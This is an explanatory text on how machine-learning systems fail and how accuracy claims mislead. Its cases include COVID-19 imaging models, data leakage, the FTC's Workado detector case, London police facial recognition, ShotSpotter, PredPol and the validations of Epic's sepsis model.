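Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies, but the software they supervised did not include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian.

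Uber made the main repairs within nine months. The software now accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and no longer suppressed braking. The Volvo's own braking system now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The company also gave every employee a way to request that testing stop over a safety concern, a kind of stopping condition it had lacked. It agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

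### COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020 many researchers tried to build models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how ill a patient would become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers from January to early October of that year. They read 319 papers in full and set most aside, usually because the methods were too poorly documented to assess. They concluded that none of the models in the remaining 61 was fit for clinical use. The two best-performing types of neural network for X-rays had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%.

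Most of the faults were in the data and the tests:

- The choice of patients carried a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 papers. Anyone could add images to some of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients labelled as having COVID-19 really had it.
- Several papers compared COVID-19 patients with children who did not have the disease. A model can score well on such data by telling adults from children.
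- In some papers, the researchers worked out the correct diagnosis from the same images they gave the model.
- In 47 papers, the only test data came from the same source as the training data.

Thirteen papers claimed to have tested their models on external data. In one of them, apparently without the researchers noticing, the "external" dataset included both datasets used to train the model.

The emergency explains some of this. Good data were scarce, and 19 of the 32 diagnostic models with clear figures used fewer than 2,000 images for development. But medical imaging research had similar weaknesses before the pandemic. Raji and colleagues cite a review that found 10 randomised trials and 81 other studies comparing image-reading models with doctors. Half of the 81 compared the model with four or fewer experts.

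Roberts and colleagues recommend that clinicians and data analysts work together. A radiologist would probably have objected immediately to the use of children's images. The review covers research papers, so it can't show how many hospitals used such models. But a hospital that chose a model by its published accuracy would have learned very little from that figure about how the model would perform on the hospital's own patients.

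### Data leakage

Testing a model on images from its training data is a form of data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested using information it would not have in real use. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, compares data leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

Suppose a hospital has 200 X-rays, two from each of 100 patients, and half of the patients are ill. A developer puts 160 randomly chosen images in the training set and keeps 40 for the test. About 32 of the 40 test images will then show a patient whose other image is in the training set. If the model has learned nothing about the disease but can recognise patients it has seen before, it will get those 32 right and guess about four of the other eight correctly. Its accuracy will be about 90% on the test but 50% on new patients. The developer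 can prevent this by dividing the patients rather than the images between the two sets.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page by Kapoor and Narayanan, sorts leakage into three main types. The example belongs to the first, where the training and test data are not properly separated. In the second, the model uses a feature it should not have, such as an antibiotic order in a model meant to predict sepsis. In the third, the test cases differ from the cases the researchers make claims about, as when all the healthy patients are children.

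Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. The count grows whenever someone checks another field, so the increase does not mean that leakage became twice as common in a year. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648 papers. The total shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be turned into a rate for machine-learning research as a whole.

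Leakage can reverse a study's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four. They say nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A buyer therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a vendor's published results, and should ask how the developers divided the data, whether they did so before any other processing, and when each feature becomes available in practice.

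### What practitioners are rewarded for

Ignorance is only part of the explanation for these mistakes, because developers have known about most of them for decades. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, working in areas such as health and farming. They found that practitioners saw data work as less prestigious than building models, and that employers and conferences rewarded it less. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem caused trouble later, often much later. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about AI projects in general, but the account of incentives fits the COVID-19 papers well. A new model could be published within weeks, while collecting a clean set of scans would have taken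 months and earned less credit.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, cites a finding by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan that developers often treat specialists from other fields as data collectors rather than equal partners. Thais argues that this attitude leads to technical errors, including illegitimate features and poorly separated data. She also blames funding that rewards researchers for exaggerating how new their work is and playing down doubts about its reliability. In one of her examples, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark and used the result in its marketing.

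Developers also seem to lose contact with the people they are building for. In a survey that Raji and colleagues cite, practitioners reported that machine-learning projects were harder to plan than ordinary software projects and involved less frequent communication with clients.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. Some of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fit the same pattern, since they were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 public incidents that occurred after launch and found that 53% had escaped the monitoring in place and came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This evidence is weak, partly because one independent researcher collected the incidents and included the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. Two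 of the six kinds of failure also count as undetected by definition, which raises the percentage.

A single case that Bajaj reports from another study is more informative. A system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The team was measuring accuracy, so its checks did not detect the loss of variety.

### The alchemy dispute

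In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at the main machine-learning conference that "machine learning has become alchemy". He was accepting an award for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. Rahimi granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as dyes and better glassmaking, but alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought trial and error was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affected health care or public debate. He asked researchers for simple experiments and theorems that would explain why their methods worked and sometimes failed.

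Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering has often come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly for lack of a theory, despite good evidence that they worked.

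The four cases support LeCun on one point, since a better theory of learning algorithms, which Rahimi mainly wanted, would have prevented none of the failures. Many of the COVID-19 papers used standard neural networks that had worked well on other images, and their faults were in the choice of patients and the tests. Watson needed more doctors and a record of how patients fared. Uber's engineers needed to know that people jaywalk, and their colleagues could have told them this.

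But building before understanding works much better when feedback is quick and independent of the builder, an advantage that LeCun's examples had and these systems mostly lacked. Someone with an early telescope could check what it showed by walking up to the distant object. Watson's users could not easily learn whether its advice was right. The feedback on the COVID-19 models usually came from more of the same flawed data. Uber's engineers did get feedback from the road, but the error that mattered most could kill someone the first time it appeared. The NTSB accepts that a system under development will make errors, but criticizes Uber for testing on public roads without enough protection against them. Steam engines had the same problem. Their boilers exploded and killed people, and inspections and safety codes did much to prevent this.

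Rahimi's demand for verifiable knowledge in systems that affect people's health is therefore fair, even if the missing knowledge was seldom mathematical. Critics now make a similar complaint about the developers of general systems. Among the four narrow systems, Google Flu Trends is the best example of a failure that a theory could have prevented. It had quick, independent feedback from the CDC every week, yet its estimates were too high for about two years. With a theory of why people search for flu, the engineers would have known that changing the search engine could change the searches. They could not have learned this from tests on past data, because the changes had not happened yet.

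## Reading an accuracy claim

Most buyers never see a product's development history. They see an accuracy figure, often a single percentage in an advertisement. Such a figure can be true and still give a badly wrong idea of how the product will perform. Six questions usually show what it means:

1. Accuracy at what? The word should mean the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, but people also use it for sensitivity or PPV.
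2. On whose data? A test on one kind of text, patient or street may say little about another.
3. Divided by what? Ten errors in 20 alerts are a disaster, and ten errors in a million scans may be excellent.
4. At which threshold? Raising the score at which a system flags a case means fewer false alerts and more missed cases.
5. Compared with what? The alternative could be chance, a simple rule or the people who do the job now.
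6. Measured by whom? It also matters how the testers would have found out about an error.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue for a similar list for comparing systems already in use. Their case is automated driving, where a company whose cars drive more miles can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. They add that the company running a system often holds the best data on it, such as the miles driven. Its own figures can therefore be useful if it publishes its definitions and, where possible, lets others repeat the analysis.

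### How the base rate changes a claim

Suppose a detector with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity examines 10,000 cases, of which 200 are true. It flags 196 of the true cases and 2% of the 9,800 others, which is another 196, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 50%. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases are true, it flags on average 9.8 of them and 199.8 of the others, and its PPV falls to about 5%.

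| True cases in 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| 200 | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 199.8 | 4.7% |

If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

The detector classifies 98% of cases correctly in every row of the table. A useless detector that never flagged anything would also score 98% with 200 true cases, and it would score 99.9% with 10 true cases.

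Developers often test on equal numbers of true cases and non-cases. A seller could then honestly report that 98% of alerts were correct, while a buyer with 10 true cases in 10,000 would find about 95% of the alerts wrong. For 90% of that buyer's alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only about one false alert among the 9,990 non-cases, a specificity of 99.99%. Anyone looking for something rare therefore needs to know the specificity to several decimal places and to estimate the base rate where they plan to use the system.

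### Workado's text detector

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that highlights sentences likely to be AI-written. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused Workado of making a false or unsubstantiated claim. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then released it for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also published their test results, which included three very different figures.

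| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Share of academic texts, human and AI-written, that the model classified correctly |
| 74.5% | The same share for non-academic texts, at best |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model detected |

Workado had advertised the result for academic text to customers who mostly wrote marketing copy. The students' lower results were also public, so Workado could have found the problem by reading them.

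The FTC also mislabelled the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it correctly flagged, as its accuracy. When it announced the case in April 2025, the FTC gave the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The sensitivity was 53.2%, and the accuracy on non-academic texts was 74.5%. If both figures come from the same test and half of its texts were AI-written, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written texts (the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%), compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

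The complaint makes a narrower comparison, which is fair because a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human submits only AI-written text. For that customer, accuracy is the same as sensitivity, and 53.2% is barely better than a coin flip. If one in 20 of the essays a teacher checks is AI-written, a detector with these rates would catch about half of the AI-written essays, and about 60% of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

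The FTC made its order final on 21 August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's order, which lasts 20 years, the company must:

- hold competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, each time it makes the claim;
- keep the test data and protocols, a record of how it kept training and test data apart, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses;
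- email its subscribers about the settlement;
- report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more.

Workado did not have to pay anything, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising noted when the FTC proposed the order. Two other groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined because it thought requiring Workado to hold evidence for its claims was enough. That requirement addresses Workado's mistake, since the company could not have justified testing a marketing tool only on research abstracts. But Workado still judges its own tests, at least until the FTC asks to see them.

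### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) point cameras at busy streets and compare each passing face with a watchlist. The list has images of about 17,000 people, mostly custody photographs, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers when the score passes a threshold.

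Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex researchers, watched six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials between June 2018 and February 2019. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019), they counted 42 alerts that officers were in a position to act on. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the software was right about eight and wrong about 14.

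So the software was right about 36% of the people whom officers stopped, and verifiably right in 19% of its alerts. In the trade magazine Police Professional, Thompson (2019) converted the second figure into an error rate, calling the system 81% inaccurate in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. This counts all 20 unchecked alerts as errors, although Fussey and Murray warn that nobody can know whether they were. Most of the 16 that officers dismissed probably were errors, but strictly the PPV could have been anywhere from 19% to 67%.

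The Met criticized the study's findings. Sky News reported that the force preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%.

Both divisions are legitimate. Dividing by faces gives a person walking past the risk of a false alert. An officer about to stop someone needs to know how likely the alert is to be correct, which requires dividing by alerts. The rate per face is nearly always tiny, because hardly anyone who walks past resembles someone on the list, and it can be equally tiny whether or not the system works.

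| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 arrests |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 arrests |
| British Transport Police, London stations, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | No correct alerts |

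The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) is the source for the first row and cites 0.0003% as evidence that the technology is "effective and accurate". The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised the figures in the last row in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The station trial had the same error rate per face as the Met's whole year, yet its only alert was wrong. One alert is far too few to judge the software, but it shows that the error rate per face cannot establish that a system is effective.

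The Met's recent results also look good when errors are counted per alert. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* found from the force's deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight, so it may rest on very few alerts. By the force's own count, more than 99% of alerts in 2025 were correct, which is far better than in the Essex trials. The force would make a stronger case by advertising this number instead of the rate per face.

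The rate per face still helps predict how many passers-by a new camera will wrongly flag. The Met plans fixed cameras for Oxford Street, which has about half a million visitors a day, according to LBC's *Smile! You're on facial recognition*. If the cameras scanned every visitor and the error rate stayed the same, they would raise one or two false alerts a day.

### Thresholds and missed faces

A low rate of false alerts can come from better software, a higher threshold or both. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system with volunteers and published the results in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, three million faces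 would produce 500 false alerts, but the Met had ten. The Met's higher threshold probably explains much of the difference.

With a higher threshold, the system misses more wanted people. In the laboratory's test at 0.6, it recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist, and at 0.64 it would recognise fewer. Counts of alerts don't measure these misses. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts, from 180,000 faces, were correct. A system that recognised one wanted person in ten could have the same record.

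Police forces can measure misses by putting their own staff on a test list and sending them past the cameras. Fussey and Murray note that the Met did this during its trials, with a separate "blue" list of officers and technicians.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. One way to check this is to compare the false alerts with all the faces scanned. If black people made up 40% of those faces, they would receive eight or more of ten false alerts by chance only about 1% of the time. If they made up half, it would happen about 5% of the time. By this comparison, the force's answer is convincing only if about half or more of the faces scanned belonged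 to black people.

The force publishes enough for outsiders to do some of these calculations. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold, watchlist size, estimated number of faces scanned and outcome for each deployment, and separates confirmed from unconfirmed alerts. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, for example, the cameras scanned about 18,285 people at a threshold of 0.64 and raised 12 alerts. Officers confirmed all 12 as correct and made seven arrests.

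### ShotSpotter and the errors nobody reports

ShotSpotter's gunfire alerts are much harder to verify than facial recognition alerts, which usually end with an identity check. The company, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, installs microphones around a city. Software picks out sounds that could be gunfire, the company's reviewers listen to the recordings, and the police get an alert with a location.

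ShotSpotter advertised 97% accuracy. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it hired, audited this figure and confirmed it for 2019 to 2021. The calculation relied on police customers to tell the company about false alerts and missed shootings, and counted an alert as correct if nobody reported a problem. Edgeworth found that the result did not depend much on differences in how often customers reported errors. That is only partly reassuring, because officers everywhere who find nothing at the scene usually can't tell whether someone fired a gun and left or a car backfired, so they have no error to report.

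Public auditors instead started from shootings that the police could confirm. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of 50,176 alerts. In 2024 New York City's comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published a breakdown of the 940 alerts that police had responded to in June 2023.

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
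| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

ShotSpotter was right 95% of the time that month, close to the advertised figure, if only the unfounded alerts count as errors, and 13% of the time if only confirmed shootings count as successes. The true PPV is between the two.

The company replied that nothing in the Chicago report reflected badly on the system's accuracy, arguing that a lack of evidence does not mean that nobody fired. This is a good argument against reading 13% as the PPV, because people fire from moving cars, revolvers leave no cartridge cases, and officers searching at night miss things. But it works equally well against the 97%, because finding no evidence of a shooting doesn't show that the alert was correct either.

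To narrow the range, a city would need evidence beyond the officers' search. It could take a random sample of unconfirmed alerts from streets with security cameras and check the footage. It could also have independent listeners judge the alert recordings, mixed with recordings of fireworks and backfires, without knowing the company's classifications. Test shots at known times and places would show how many shots the system misses, but not how often it mistakes other noises for gunfire.

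### Plainfield's crime predictions

PredPol, the software that Ensign and colleagues simulated, predicted where and during which police shift a given type of crime was likely. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

The reporters took 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 and looked for a matching crime in the police reports. Fewer than 100 predictions matched, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The reporters counted only predictions for places that the police did not patrol, so patrols preventing the predicted crimes cannot explain the low rate. A police captain told them that the department had hardly used the software.

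The Markup's count gives a low success rate but no baseline to compare it with. Suppose a town has 600 areas of the size the software uses, three shifts a day and one burglary a day. A randomly chosen area and shift then has a 1 in 1,800 chance of a burglary, or about 0.06%. Software with a 0.4% success rate would be right about seven times as often as chance and still wrong 996 times in 1,000. A free map of last year's burglaries might do just as well, but we can't tell from The Markup's count.

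Mohler, Short and colleagues, a team that included PredPol's founders, reported in 2015 that their method had predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts in field trials. The Plainfield count lacks such a comparison, but a police chief can't work out from a ratio alone how often patrols would find anything, because doubling a very low success rate leaves it very low. In Plainfield, police following the predictions would have visited more than 230 places for each one with a matching crime report, so the software would have been a poor guide for patrols even if it beat every alternative.

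### What an adequate claim would state

Workado could have written an adequate advertisement without doing any new tests, because the students' results and the facts in the FTC's complaint answer most of the six questions:

> Our detector uses a model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. In their tests it classified 98.3% of academic texts correctly. On other texts its best result was 74.5%, when it detected 53.2% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written ones. If one in 20 of the texts you check is AI-written, about six in ten of the detector's warnings will be wrong. The students trained the model only on research abstracts and ChatGPT's imitations of them. We have not tested it on marketing copy or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. We have also not tested the cut-offs for our red, orange and green highlighting, or compared the detector with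 a human reader.

The 4% is the estimate worked out above from the two lower test results. Workado should replace it with the exact figure if the students' data contain one, and correct the line about warnings to match. The advertisement would still be short enough to print beside the price, and marketers would learn from it that the tool misses nearly half of AI-written text outside academic writing.

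## Testing a vendor's claim independently: sepsis prediction in hospitals

Even a full and honest accuracy claim is based on the seller's test cases, which may differ from the buyer's, so the product has to be tested again to see whether the claim holds for the buyer. Researchers at several hospitals have done this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. The first version did much worse than the vendor had reported. The second did about as well as reported, but most of its alerts were still false.

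Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and early treatment saves lives. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the tool, says that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often can't tell while it is developing. A reliable early warning would therefore be valuable.

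### The product

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic's sepsis model runs inside that software. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it combines a patient's latest data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

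Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

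Both versions are still in wide use. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations used version 1, according to Epic's count, cited in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Choices in a validation

Anyone who tests the model must first make five choices, and each can change the result:

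1. Which patients to include. Emergency patients who go home within hours rarely have sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below the others.
2. What counts as sepsis, and when it began. Researchers, regulators and billing departments use different definitions.
3. Which alert threshold to use. This changes the sensitivity and the positive predictive value (PPV), but not the AUROC.
4. Whether to count hospital stays or single predictions. One stay can contain hundreds of predictions.
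5. Whether to drop predictions made after doctors had already begun to act.

Vendors make the same choices, so two honest tests of one model can produce very different figures.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The table shows the results, with some cells calculated by subtraction.

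| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. But with a higher threshold, the model would have caught fewer than the 33% of sepsis cases it did catch, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC.

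Epic's better argument was that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise. The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, and Epic said the model would probably have identified them if the hospital had been using it live. That is about one such patient for every 38 alerts. Some hospitals might accept that ratio if their staff kept responding to the alerts.

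Epic also said that its customers had complete transparency into the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the accuracy figures were on a website for customers. The website helps hospitals that have already bought the software, but patients and most outside researchers could not see the figures.

### The dispute over billing codes

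Singh traced the gap between the two AUROCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC.

Epic had measured how well the model predicted billed sepsis. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting that analysis wrong, but he thought hospitals and patients need to know something else. Using billing records to stand for sepsis is the same kind of problem as using the cost of care to stand for health need. It also weakens Epic's argument about purpose. A case that every doctor missed would have no billing code and no antibiotic order, so the patients Epic most wanted the model to find were the least likely to appear in its training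 data as sepsis cases.

### How an antibiotic order inflates a score

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, often before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, so using these orders to predict sepsis is a form of data leakage.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 40 of them, and also for 100 patients who never develop sepsis. A model that flags everyone with an antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 89%. For a simple yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the two, or about 0.85. Doctors learn nothing from these alerts, because each one follows a decision they have already made. If the tester counts only predictions made before the antibiotic order, no patient has a flag yet and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

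Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 for this problem on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In about 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

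| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The three rows describe the same model at the same hospital. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.87, although that figure includes predictions made after patients already had sepsis.

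Reliance on doctors' orders is only part of the reason the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay, the model also has less data of every kind. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and neither model was useful at that stage. The lack of early data therefore probably explains a good part of the original model's fall, and reliance on doctors' orders some of the rest.

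### Version 2 in four health systems

For version 2, Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. A patient meets it when staff suspect an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and organ function worsens by a set amount around the same time.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had first retrained the model on its own records. Epic staff had told the researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 in the company's own tests. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

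| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV, whole encounters | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PPV, single predictions over four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Epic's claim about the AUROC held up. The AUROC at Michigan was slightly below the company's range, and those at Emory and MetroHealth were well above it. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes their more favourable findings on version 2 more credible.

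Most alerts were nevertheless false at every site. Michigan's PPV follows from three numbers in the study:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.041}{0.60 \times 0.041 + 0.17 \times 0.959} \approx 0.13.$$

Of 10,000 patients, 410 have sepsis, and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags about 1,630 (17%) of the 9,590 patients without sepsis. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4%.

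MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of any site and a higher specificity than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct (a lower PPV) because sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon. A hospital therefore can't choose between two sepsis models by comparing AUROCs from different places, or predict how reliable its own alerts will be from another hospital's PPV.

Version 2 improved on version 1, but by less than it first appears. Its AUROC of 0.92 is not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the patients and the definition of sepsis had both changed. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, with a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and roughly doubled the share of alerts that were correct.

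Version 2's performance also dropped much less when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site.

### What the exclusions may hide

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If they are all counted as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan caught about 42% of all cases there.

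Doctors had probably already noticed many of the patients who became septic so quickly, so leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to test whether alerts add to what doctors know. But a hospital director who reads "60% sensitivity" would probably assume it covers every patient with sepsis.

The hospitals were also using version 2's alerts during the study. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so some alerts may have counted as correct partly because doctors acted on them. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common than before the switch from version 1. The hospitals had already been getting version 1's alerts, so the switch was a smaller change than introducing alerts for the first time.

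A harder problem is that Sepsis-3 counts only patients whom someone eventually treated. If the model correctly flags a patient with sepsis and nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the study counts the alert as false. Singh had criticised Epic's billing codes for a similar weakness. To find such patients, doctors would have to review the records by hand, which would be very slow for 227,091 encounters.

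### Changing the definition

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. Clinicians never saw the scores, so alerts could not affect treatment. The researchers had trained the model on local records using the Sepsis-3 definition, then tested it on 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis.

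| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gave the highest PPV, partly because more than twice as many patients meet its definition of sepsis. A vendor could pick whichever definition improves the figure it wants to advertise. Under Sepsis-3, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at very high thresholds that few patients reached.

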